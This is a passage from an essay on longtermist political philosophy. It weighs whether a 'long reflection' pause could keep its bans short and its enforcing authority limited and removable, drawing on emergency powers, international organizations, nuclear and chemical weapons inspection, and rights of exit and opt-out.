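Human biology raises the same problem. A ban on editing the genes of embryos that will become children would be clear enough, though hard to police. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. But parents can change the population without any editing. Some American companies already sell them genetic predictions about their embryos, including predictions of intelligence. If parents' choices among embryos shifted a trait by a fifth of a standard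 deviation in each generation, and the gains kept adding up, then after ten generations the average person would be where only about 2% of people are now, although no clinic had done anything dramatic. Preventing this would require regulating how ordinary couples choose embryos.

Lists also grow when people find substitutes for what is banned. A 1961 international treaty covers narcotics such as heroin and cocaine, and governments adopted another in 1971 to cover LSD, amphetamines and similar drugs. In 1988, they began to monitor 12 chemicals used to make drugs, including acetone. That list has since more than doubled, partly because manufacturers kept switching to unlisted chemicals.

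Lists of prohibited acts do not always grow. The Antarctic and outer space rules have stayed about as short as they were at the beginning, and the restrictions on recombinant DNA became looser. The drug treaties differ from the others mainly because millions of people want drugs and thousands can make them. This suggests that a list stays short when few people want to do what it prohibits, or when they have to wait only briefly. For now, a ban on sending ships to other stars could probably stay short, since nobody can launch one and nobody would lose money. But companies, armies and patients would want superintelligence, and the proposed ban on it has already grown to include six precursors.

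Defenders of the long reflection could keep the list of banned acts short by accepting that it will be incomplete. They would ban a few sudden acts, such as claiming much of the galaxy, and allow slow changes even if those might also turn out to be irreversible. This gives up part of what Ord asked for in *The Precipice*, but slow changes at least leave people time to notice and object. Someone who thinks humanity will probably lose its way gradually would still need something closer to a general pause, and would have to answer Hanson's argument about the power a pause would require.

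### Explicitly temporary commitments

MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, in Forethought's 2025 series, is closer to a short list of measures than to a general pause. It lists four ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, governing space, slowing the intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI speeds up AI research), and making explicitly temporary commitments. His model for the temporary commitments is the satellite organization Intelsat.

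Intelsat's history shows that members can substantially change temporary terms when they replace them. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the investment and the votes, and its share could not fall below half. The members planned to have permanent arrangements by 1970, but they did not agree on them until 1971, and the interim rules stayed in force until the new terms took effect in 1973. The other countries still got much of what they wanted, including a rule that no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new governing board. If the members had made the 1964 terms permanent, the United States could have refused to reopen them.

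Expiry dates would help limit the growing list of controls. Officials who wanted to keep controlling a precursor would have to persuade a legislature again every few years and report what they had learned in the meantime. Without expiry dates, opponents would have to organize a repeal. The biologists at Asilomar had to do something like this within seven months, and it worked partly because they all wanted to get back to the laboratory.

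However, temporary bans are a poor way to protect something for a very long time. Suppose a ban lasts 20 years and legislators are 90% likely to renew it each time. It has about a 66% chance of lasting a century, which takes four renewals, and about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years, which takes 49. If the ban is on building superintelligence or launching spacecraft to other stars, a single lapse may be enough for someone to go ahead.

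Legislators could treat the two kinds of measure differently. A pause on developing advanced AI, or a rule about which research tools a company may use, could expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, because if letting it lapse proved to be a mistake, there would usually be time to restore it. A ban on an irreversible act should continue by default, as the Antarctic ban does, with regular reviews at which people can lift it. The first review should come less than 50 years after the ban takes effect, and lifting the ban should not require every country's consent.

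## Whether the enforcing authority can be kept limited and removable

Even a short list of bans needs somebody to enforce it between reviews. Critics of the long reflection expect any institution strong enough to do this to grow and outlast its purpose. Emergency powers, international organizations and weapons inspection provide evidence on whether the critics are right.

### Ord's minimum and Popper's necessary evil

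In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that people usually manage risks by trial and error, which does not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. He therefore wants institutions that can detect new dangers early and act decisively, in some cases by getting most of the world's countries to respond quickly. He considers options ranging from improving minor agencies to reforming the UN Security Council or creating new bodies. But because he fears a world government, he would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to keep one or two countries from endangering everyone.

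How small the minimum can be depends on who can do the damage. If only large countries can, a treaty and some inspectors may be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a world in which one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he says that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect people against many such dangers, and that the strength of the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability of those dangers. He also discusses their drawbacks. Someone could accept both Ord's principle and Bostrom's scenario and conclude that even the bare minimum requires a great deal of authority.

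Popper thought any state raises the same difficulty. In a 1954 lecture, which a Korean blog reposted as *국가는 필요악이니 강력한 자유주의 전통을 세우라*, he called the state "an evil, though a necessary one". He argued that it has to be more powerful than any citizen or company to protect people from them, and that good institutions can reduce but never eliminate the danger that it will misuse this power. In chapter 17 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he called controlling the controller the most fundamental problem of politics.

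He would have objected even to a well-behaved controller. In the same lecture, he imagined a world of people so gentle that nobody harmed anyone. The weak would still have no legal right to be left alone and would owe the strong gratitude for their kindness. *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (Buráň, 2025) compares this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever they live at somebody's mercy, even if that person never interferes with them. By this standard, people would be unfree as soon as they came under the rule of guardians they could not dismiss, even if those guardians were perfectly honest.

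Popper's main remedy was to have officials apply fixed rules instead of using their own discretion. He considered a law under which citizens forfeit property they misuse far less dangerous than one that lets officials requisition property when they see fit, because a parliament can control the first law and people can amend it in the light of experience. He wrote that discretionary powers are "liable to grow quickly", since each decision makes others necessary and there is no institutional way to correct them. He thought such powers also make people suspect that hidden forces are running things.

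A ban on irreversible acts could follow his advice. The law could authorize officials to seize any unlicensed craft built to leave the solar system, instead of letting them confiscate whatever they think might lead to lock-in. But inventors would eventually find something dangerous that the law did not mention, and officials would then ask for more discretion.

### Emergency powers

The United States has kept unusually good records of what happens to emergency powers after a legislature grants them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and gain powers in 137 legal provisions. Some of these provisions allow the president to take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*).

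The National Emergencies Act has two safeguards, and neither has worked well. The first is that an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that the act's drafters did not foresee that presidents would simply renew emergencies every year. The second is that Congress can vote to end an emergency sooner. This originally took only a majority in each house, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional unless the president could veto them. When both houses voted in 2019 to end an emergency on the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him.

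The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iranians were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but every president since then has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said the emergency was still in effect largely to provide a legal basis for settling who owned the Shah's disputed assets.

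This case is famous partly because it is extreme. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and the attacks of September 2001. As of June 2026:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| A president revoked it | 22 |
| Still in effect | 9 |
| Expired without renewal | 1 |
| Never clearly ended or renewed | 1 |

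Presidents have given up emergency powers. They revoked the emergency over apartheid South Africa after six years and the one over Panama after two. But in four of the 22 cases, the order that revoked an emergency also declared a new one on a closely related subject. Only one emergency expired, in 2013. It concerned Russian uranium, and the president had already declared another that protected the same property. On this evidence, automatic expiry did almost nothing, and emergencies ended when presidents no longer wanted them.

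Presidents also found new uses for these powers. They treated a 1977 law on economic emergencies as a general license to impose sanctions, and Goitein says Congress largely went along. In 2025, Trump used the same law to put tariffs on nearly every country, although it does not mention tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled against him in February 2026. Trump declared nine emergencies in his first eight months back in office, whereas The Spokesman-Review (2025) reports an average of about seven per four-year term since 1981.

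Goitein's account also includes some evidence against the critics, since she found surprisingly little abuse before 2019. Presidents had declared only five emergencies that did not involve the sanctions law, each in response to a sudden event such as Hurricane Katrina. For more than forty years, presidents' self-restraint prevented much of the abuse that the legal safeguards could not.

Forty years is a short time for a long reflection, however. Suppose that each leader of the enforcing authority serves four years and has a 2% chance of being someone who abuses its powers. Over a century, the chance of getting at least one such leader is about 40%. Over a thousand years it is

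1 − 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

Expiry works better when someone other than the holder of the powers must approve the renewal. In August 2025, Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act, although none of the 137 emergency provisions covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the period, and his control lapsed in September. One case proves little, but it suggests that the main defect in the National Emergencies Act is that the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them.

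### How international organizations end

International organizations are a better comparison for an authority that many countries would set up together, and they cease to exist more often than people tend to think. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counted 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Half of those had lasted less than twenty years.

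These figures overstate how often governments stop what they have started. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organizations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Only about 110, or a fifth of all those founded, were dissolved, expired or fell into disuse. Organizations with global membership, which are the most like a worldwide authority, also died less often than regional ones (28% compared with 41%). Security organizations seemed to die more often than others, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis counted replacement as survival.

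Large organizations are also less likely to die. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) studied 150 organizations and found that those with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of a small organization's risk of dying in any given year, depending on the statistical model. Only four large ones in the sample had died without a replacement. Three of these, the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's economic council and the commission that supervised the Rhineland after the First World War, ended after major upheavals. The fourth, a bureau that promoted computing, lost out to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

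Organizations with more staff may last longer because their staff work to preserve them. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other countries to pay more. But countries may also hire more people for organizations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra don't try to determine which explanation is right, and they had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations.

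They also looked at whether founding treaties contained sunset clauses or amendment procedures, and found no clear effect on survival. This is weak evidence that such clauses make no difference, because the analysis combines the two, although a sunset clause ends an organization and an amendment procedure helps it adapt. The estimate is also so imprecise that it is compatible with such clauses cutting the risk of death by three quarters or doubling it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data are more informative on expiry. Only four of her 218 dead organizations ended when their treaties ran out. But most treaties set no end date, so her figure shows that governments rarely use sunset clauses and doesn't measure how well they would work.

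Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, argues that many organizations become "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress on their founding purpose. An enforcing authority could also decay in this way. It would not be tyrannical, but it might fail to stop a starship from leaving.

Few of these organizations had the kind of power that worries Hanson. The European Commission of the Danube came closest. European powers set it up in 1856 to keep the mouth of the river open to shipping, and it had its own ships, police and courts. It could collect fees from passing vessels and borrow money, so its members could not easily cut off its funding. A change in the balance of power ended it just before the Second World War.

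In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks are a leading cause of such organizations ending. A world authority that kept the peace and had no rivals would be less likely to fade away, because it would avoid the wars and shifts of power that ended the League and the Danube commission. It may also be more like a national government, which has an army and can raise taxes, than like the Universal Postal Union. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that many former colonies still struggle to get rid of dysfunctional institutions that the colonizers set up.

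The critics' factual claim is therefore about half right. Temporary powers often become permanent when the people who hold them can renew them, and large organizations rarely disappear. But governments have abolished or abandoned many bodies that depended on them for money and cooperation, so how long an authority lasts depends partly on what it needs from others.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspection

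Weapons inspection comes closest to the kind of enforcement a narrow ban would need, and no single body controls all of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors report their findings to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board can punish a country only by withdrawing the agency's help, so it refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force.

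The system has never come close to becoming a world government, and its failures have mostly been failures to act. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited an Iraqi research center without discovering that scientists in other buildings on the site were working on a bomb. Governments responded by giving the agency wider access. In North Korea, inspectors took samples in 1992 and found that the country had not declared all its plutonium. The board referred the case to the Security Council the next year, but the Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. By then North Korea had announced that it was leaving the treaty.

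Dividing the work also failed to prevent a punishment that the evidence did not support, because a country with a powerful army can go straight to the third stage. In March 2003, the agency's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later without a new resolution from the Council, and they found no such program.

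The long-term record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Today nine do. Inspection explains only part of this, because alliances, cost and fear of retaliation have also deterred countries.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began work in 1997, confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 metric tons. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no country is known to have requested one. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organization's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

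The organization's limits became clear in Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. Syria gave up the weapons it declared, but its government kept using chemical weapons. In 2015, the Security Council set up a temporary team to identify who was responsible for the attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government for several of them, including a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in 2017. Later that year, Russia, Syria's ally, ended the team by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

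The organization's members then voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name the culprits. Critics of enforcing authorities could say this expanded its power, since a body that had mainly gathered facts was now also assigning blame. But the members approved the change in an open vote, after a veto had blocked the alternative, and the organization still couldn't punish anyone itself and could only recommend measures to its members.

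### Who renews the authority

Hanson's veto argument applies to a pause that continues until people agree to end it. The pause's designers could instead make the authority's powers expire unless people agreed to renew them. A ban on an irreversible act may still have to continue by default, but the body that enforces it does not need the same protection. The inspectors' mandate, budget and leadership could come up for renewal every few years while the ban stayed in force, and a second inspectorate could take over if the first lost its mandate.

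Reversing the default removes the small group's power to keep the pause going, but it does not prevent people from getting so used to the pause that they keep renewing it. In the earlier example, 20 blocs of countries vote every 25 years. With the default reversed, the authority might continue only if at least 15 of them vote for it. If each bloc is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others, the authority has about an 80% chance of surviving any one vote but almost no chance of surviving all 40 in a thousand years. If habit makes each bloc 95% likely to vote for it, the chance of surviving all 40 rises to about 99%.

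A stricter rule would not help much. If renewal had to be unanimous, it would fail almost two times in three even when each bloc was 95% likely to agree. But every bloc would then have a veto like the one Russia used to protect Syria, and a country planning a forbidden launch could first remove the inspectors by voting against renewal. Requiring a three-quarters vote seems more sensible, provided that the authority itself has no vote.

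### Criticism of the ban

Free criticism is the best available answer to habituation. People who want to lift the ban should be able to say so, organize and run for office. The authority could also be required to pay for an independent report before each renewal that sets out the strongest case for closing it down. Schmidt and Barrett recommend making institutions "better at getting better" through experiments and learning, and such a report would be one way to do this.

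Critics would still be at a disadvantage, because they could not point to a successful example of what they wanted to do and might be unable to see the evidence that it was dangerous. If inspectors stopped somebody from making a new pathogen, they could not safely publish the recipe, so outsiders would have to trust the inspectors' claim that the danger was real. A panel of critics with access to the secrets would help, although its members could not tell the public everything they knew.

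People might also hear all the arguments and still prefer a quiet world. Hanson would see this as his prediction coming true. But if they could change their minds at the next vote, and nobody had punished the dissenters, Popper would have had less to object to. The disagreement would then be about whether people had chosen well.

### Dividing the powers

Hanson also fears that any power able to limit competition between cultures would end up fixing everyone's values. One way to make this harder is to have separate bodies detect, judge and punish breaches, as in weapons inspection. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power. If all three must cooperate and they decide independently, the chance that the abuse succeeds is 0.1%.

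The same division makes real breaches harder to stop. If each body is 90% likely to do its job properly, the chance that all three do is

0.9³ ≈ 73%

That would be far too low for a ban that one breach could defeat. Several inspectorates would help, because only one needs to notice. With three, each 90% likely to detect a breach, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, and the overall figure rises to about 81%. Most of the remaining failures would come from the judges and enforcers. A court could reduce these failures by ordering a short halt on weak evidence and requiring strong evidence for a longer one.

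These calculations assume that the bodies are independent. Even if they are formally separate, the same few governments could dominate all of them, or worldwide public opinion could push them all in the same direction, which is close to what Hanson means by "global mobs".

Dividing the authority also does not reduce the supervision that a ban requires. If the ban covered ordinary choices, three bodies would interfere with them instead of one. Only limiting the ban to a short list of acts can address that part of Hanson's argument.

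### Removing the officials

Popper compared institutions to fortresses, which "must be well designed and manned". An enforcing authority's staff would have careers to protect, and Debre and Dijkstra's results suggest that a large staff may be good at protecting them. The chemical weapons organization reduces this problem by generally limiting staff to seven years. It loses experience as a result, but few of its inspectors can expect to spend their whole careers there. An enforcing authority could copy the rule and depend on yearly contributions from many countries, instead of collecting its own income as the Danube commission did.

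Governments can also misuse the power to dismiss officials. In 2002, the United States led the campaign that removed the chemical weapons organization's first director-general, José Bustani. Members voted 48 to 7 against him, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organization, while American officials accused him of mismanagement. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. Requiring a stated reason and a hearing before dismissal would protect honest inspectors, though it would also make bad ones harder to remove.

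These rules answer Hanson's worry about permanence only if the authority obeys them. Popper pointed out that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police and hangmen, who may stop cooperating. An authority with AI police that never refused an order would not have this weakness. The enforcing authority should therefore have no army of its own, human or automated, and should rely on forces that its members lend it and can recall.

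An authority that relies on its members' military power could easily stop a small country, but it might be unable to stop the strongest one. Suppose one country has 40% of the world's military power. The others have 60% between them, so they could probably enforce a ban against it if they stayed united, and they could also refuse to enforce a ban they no longer believed in. If that country's share grew to 55%, the others could not stop it even if they all cooperated. The members would have to prevent any country from getting that far ahead, which is a much bigger job than watching launch sites.

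## Rights to leave or opt out

Renewal votes help people who can form a majority or a large minority. They do little for someone who loses every vote, such as a member of a small church that considers the pause wrong. An exit right would let her leave her community or country for another. An opt-out right would let her stay but exempt her from some or all of the common rules.

Both critics and defenders of the long reflection have reasons to want rights to leave or opt out. Critics fear an authority that nobody can escape, and a ruler has less power over people who can leave. Defenders want humanity to find out which ways of living are best, and where people choose to move is evidence about this.

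### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organization that is getting worse can complain and try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Popper's test for a state depends on voice, since voters dismiss a bad government while staying where they are. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) looked at how exit affects governments.

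Governments sometimes govern better when people leave. In the late 1950s, about 15 of every 1,000 people in Ireland emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the parties accepted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. East Germany was losing people to West Germany at the same time, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them. So emigration restrains a government only if the government cannot, or will not, prevent people from leaving.

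Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who leave are often those who would have complained the loudest. Suppose 45 of 100 citizens want a reform. If 20 of those 45 emigrate, support falls from 45% to 31% (25 of 80). Hirschman mentions a study of Italy before the First World War in which higher emigration was associated with a lower socialist vote. But he also suggests that European governments may have felt safe extending the vote because so many discontented people had emigrated to America.

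Leaving and protesting can also reinforce each other. In September 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Within weeks, hundreds of thousands more were demonstrating at home, some chanting that they were staying, and in November the Berlin Wall opened.

Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families would leave a chief who kept too many women for himself or let food run short, so no chief could gather much power. Hirschman notes that societies like this, which relied on exit alone, were no match for centralized ones that did not let people leave. This weakness matters for the long reflection, and MacAskill fears a similar outcome under laissez-faire.

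### Nozick's communities and Kukathas's islands

Robert Nozick based a political ideal on the freedom to leave in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains the thought experiment behind it. In it, everyone can create a world by imagining it, and the inhabitants of that world can leave by imagining others. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. Since people want different things, there will be many stable worlds, and none will be best for everybody.

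In real life, communities take the place of the imagined worlds. A minimal state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and ensures people can leave. Beyond that, "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others" (Nozick, quoted in Mark Friedman, *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*). Communities can be communist or strictly religious if their members agree. Nozick thought people and their relationships were so complex that nobody was likely to design the ideal society, even if there were only one (Essential Scholars, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023), and Popper would have agreed.

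Nozick's framework also answers a complaint about MacAskill's charter cities. Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022) asks readers whether they would vote to become subjects of an anarchist experiment. Under Nozick's rules they would not have to, because only volunteers would move in, though the volunteers' children would have no such choice.

Bader points out that real communities differ from imagined worlds in two ways. First, moving between real communities is burdensome. Suppose someone rates life in her community at 5 and life in another at 7, but moving would make her worse off by 3. She will stay, but it would be wrong to take this as a sign of approval. Second, real communities can harm or coerce each other, whereas imagined worlds are isolated.

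In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as a group of islands with competing and overlapping authorities, none of which stands above all the rest. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if life on some islands is not liberal at all. An association sets its own rules, and members who won't follow them leave or are excluded.

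Kukathas defends the right to leave on grounds of conscience. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he says that people's basic interest is in never having to serve or become implicated in "ends we find repugnant", rather than in choosing their own ends. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim but argue that a right to leave does not protect conscience well enough. An obvious difficulty is that people who leave may lose their property. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled some members for joining another church, and in 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that they had no claim to any of the colony's property, which left them with almost nothing.

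A government could make leaving easier. But according to Friedman, Kukathas (2012) argues in *E pluribus plurum* that a state which guards the right to leave has to decide how easy leaving should be, and that it will use its power to reshape society in its own interests. Friedman replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, not any that has existed. This reply may save Nozick's theory, but it does not help the long reflection, which would need a real authority.

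### Conscience and the long reflection

Schliesser uses Kukathas's idea to explain why longtermism makes some people angry. He thinks *What We Owe the Future* never uses the word "conscience", which is odd because its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery. Benjamin Lay inspired that campaign, and his writings appeal to conscience. Schliesser expects MacAskill to recommend things that many people find repugnant, and gives MacAskill's views on human enhancement as an example. People who feel nobody has considered their objections become indignant and then resist.

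This objection is stronger against some versions of the long reflection than others. A rule that parents must improve their children's genes would make some people do something they find repugnant, whereas a ban on launching starships would not. By Kukathas's standard, a short list of prohibitions is easier to defend than a program to make everybody open-minded. But a ban could still violate the conscience of someone who believed that God had commanded people to fill the heavens. A pacifist might also object to paying for the forces that uphold the ban, though the authority could let such people pay for something else.

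Benjamin Lay's life shows why a right to opt out can be more valuable than a right to leave. He left Barbados around 1720, appalled by slavery there, and the island kept slavery until 1834. Later, in Pennsylvania, he stayed near slaveholding Quakers, refused to use anything that slaves had made, and disrupted meetings until the Quakers disowned him. In 1758, a year before his death, Philadelphia's Quakers agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Lay could hardly have changed Barbados by staying, but the Pennsylvania Quakers would have faced less protest against slavery if he had left.

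### What migration reveals

MacAskill wants "fairly free migration" during the long reflection. He writes that when people move from one society to another, their move is at least some evidence that the second is better for them. Reason magazine welcomed this as a way for people to vote with their feet. Moving takes money and effort, so it is better evidence of what people want than a survey answer.

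Larks accepts much of this in the 2022 essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, noting that communist regimes had to keep their people in at gunpoint. But a society can also attract migrants by living off other societies. It might be good at begging or extortion, or it might have few children and rely on people raised elsewhere.

The second case could mislead an observer. Suppose two countries have a million people each. In the first, couples have three children on average, so the next generation numbers 1.5 million, and half a million of them move to the second country. Couples there have only one child on average, so they produce half a million people, and the migrants bring the total back to a million. Both populations stay constant, and people always move from the first country to the second. Someone who counted migrants would tell every country to copy the second one, but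 if they all did, the world's population would halve with each generation.

This doesn't refute MacAskill's claim, because he said only that a society was better for the people who moved there. Even if a place depends on migrants, other societies may still be able to learn from it. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, more people died in London than were born there, and the city grew only because others kept arriving. The migrants were still right that London offered higher wages and more freedom than their villages.

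A more serious problem is that a society can attract migrants by extorting labor from people who cannot leave. In the eighteenth century, French settlers chose to move to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where hundreds of thousands of slaves produced the sugar that made the colony rich. The settlers' choices showed only what the colony was like for settlers. Migration is good evidence about a society only if everyone who lives there is free to leave, and even then it leaves out animals and people not yet born.

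Larks's other objection is that MacAskill's suggested limit on any country's population might stop the migration that is supposed to show which countries people find attractive. Larks thinks the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer everyone else. If so, the United States might have to halt immigration at once and perhaps deport people, and nobody could show that they preferred it by moving there. If a country were only approaching its limit, people might rush to get in before it closed, as depositors rush to withdraw their money from a failing bank.

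The objection depends on how the limit works. A limit on population alone would affect India and China long before the United States, which has less than a quarter of India's population. It would also do little to prevent domination, since a country's power depends on much more than its population. A limit based on power would fall hardest on rich, strong countries, where many migrants want to go. So a limit that was better at preventing domination would also interfere more with MacAskill's evidence from migration.

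Larks also rejects MacAskill's comparison with antitrust law, which forbids certain unfair methods of gaining a monopoly but allows a company to gain one by being better than its rivals. Larks would treat countries the same way, stopping them from growing through slavery, for example, but not through immigration or births. Antitrust authorities can also block mergers, so the analogy would justify a rule against annexing other countries. Such rules would leave people free to migrate, but a country could still come to dominate the world by attracting migrants.

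### No other jurisdiction

Even unrestricted migration would not let anyone escape a worldwide rule. A Dane who dislikes Danish taxes can move to Switzerland, but moving would not free her from a ban on launching starships that both countries enforce. She could escape the ban permanently only by settling in another star system, which the long reflection would postpone.

Voice (trying to change the rules from within) becomes more important when people cannot leave. Hirschman observed that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries feel they have nowhere else to go. They therefore try to influence opinion and policy, and they tend to accept reforms that owners elsewhere would escape by moving their money. People under a worldwide rule would also have nowhere else to go, so they might try harder to change it, provided that the authority let them speak and counted their votes.

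The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whose book the IEA (2021) reviewed, argues that people are freer when they have more opportunities to move. On his view, a worldwide rule restricts freedom more than the same rule in one country. But the reviewer adds that some preferences are impermissible because they harm others without their consent. Defenders of the long reflection believe that the preference for a premature launch is one of these.

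Andrew Kao suggests avoiding the conflict by holding the long reflection on the way to other stars. If the trip takes thousands of years or more, passengers will have plenty of time to think and to restructure their society as they see fit. This would address the worry that settlers will carry today's values with them, but only if the passengers kept reflecting and acted on what they learned, which nobody on Earth could make them do. If they decided halfway that leaving had been a mistake, they would also need enough fuel to turn around.

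Pope, in *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, sees merit in both positions. He says it is fair to argue that there should be no problem if some people want to take part in a new form of life and others don't. But he also thinks that, past some threshold, the economics of spaceflight will lock in key features of a civilization. Although he does not want totalitarian rule, he concludes that some rather rigid and widespread governance is needed to keep people from making a flawed civilization permanent.

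Both of his points can be true because they apply to different acts. A community that lives without money mainly affects its own members, but a group that claims the galaxy also decides for everyone who stayed behind.

### North Korea's withdrawal

A country cannot move, so its closest equivalent to leaving is withdrawing from a treaty. Under Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, a member may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice.

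North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors demanded to see two sites it had not declared, it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

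The other members have never agreed on whether North Korea really left. At later meetings, even after its nuclear test in 2006, officials put its nameplate away so that nobody would have to settle the question.

The withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the problem, because a ban on leaving does little if nobody enforces the treaty. North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it withdrew, and it would probably have built a bomb even if the treaty had not let members leave. In 1997 it also tried to withdraw from the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. The UN replied that this treaty has no withdrawal clause, so a member can leave only if all the others agree. North Korea later resumed filing reports under it but kept its prison camps.

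Still, the clause gave North Korea a legal argument that inspections were over, which made it easier for governments that opposed sanctions to call for more talks. It also helped North Korea by setting too short a notice period. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that turning the plutonium in spent reactor fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months, so a country could finish that work before its notice ran out. In 2009, the Security Council encouraged countries that sell nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from any buyer that withdrew.

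Exit clauses also make governments more willing to sign treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it has an exit clause. Only North Korea announced its withdrawal during the treaty's first fifty years, so one could call the clause a success.

For a ban that has to last much longer, that record would not be good enough. One withdrawal every fifty years comes to 20 in a thousand years. If withdrawals happened at random at that rate, the chance of getting through a thousand years without any would be

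e⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. A single case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if withdrawals were ten times rarer, the chance would be only about 14%. The world has survived one more country with nuclear weapons. It could not undo a withdrawal by a country that went on to claim most of the galaxy.

### Opting out of everything but a short list

One compromise is to let communities opt out of every common rule except a short list of prohibitions on acts that would bind everyone else. Nozick came close to this idea in a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. He divided ethics into layers and said that a society may enforce only the "ethics of respect", the layer made up of rights against interference by others, while people could accept or reject the other layers.

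Under such a design, a community could ignore the worldwide debate about values. It could abolish private property, refuse modern medicine or give its members new biological abilities, even if most of the world had decided to wait. It could build a town on Mars whose residents were free to come home, but it could not claim other stars or build AI that would let it rule its neighbors forever. The list of forbidden actions would be subject to the same limits as any narrow ban.

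The arrangement has small-scale precedents. Congress exempted many Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. These exemptions burden other Americans very little but may burden Amish children more, since someone with eight years of schooling will find it harder to leave the community. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered what the children wanted.

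So communities could not opt out of letting their members leave, which brings back Kukathas's question of how easy leaving should be. The authority could require a few things that an outsider can check: that adults can walk out, that nobody holds their children or documents to stop them, and that every teenager learns that other ways of life exist. It could leave disputes over property to contracts that people sign when they join. Someone like the expelled Hutterites would still lose a great deal, but to prevent every loss that comes with leaving, the authority would have to supervise every community's internal affairs.

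Communities would also have to admit inspectors, because otherwise an exempt community would be the natural place to prepare a forbidden act. Inspectors could check only for equipment that such an act requires, which is easier for starships than for AI. They might rarely visit a closed religious community with no computers, but would often visit a community of AI researchers.

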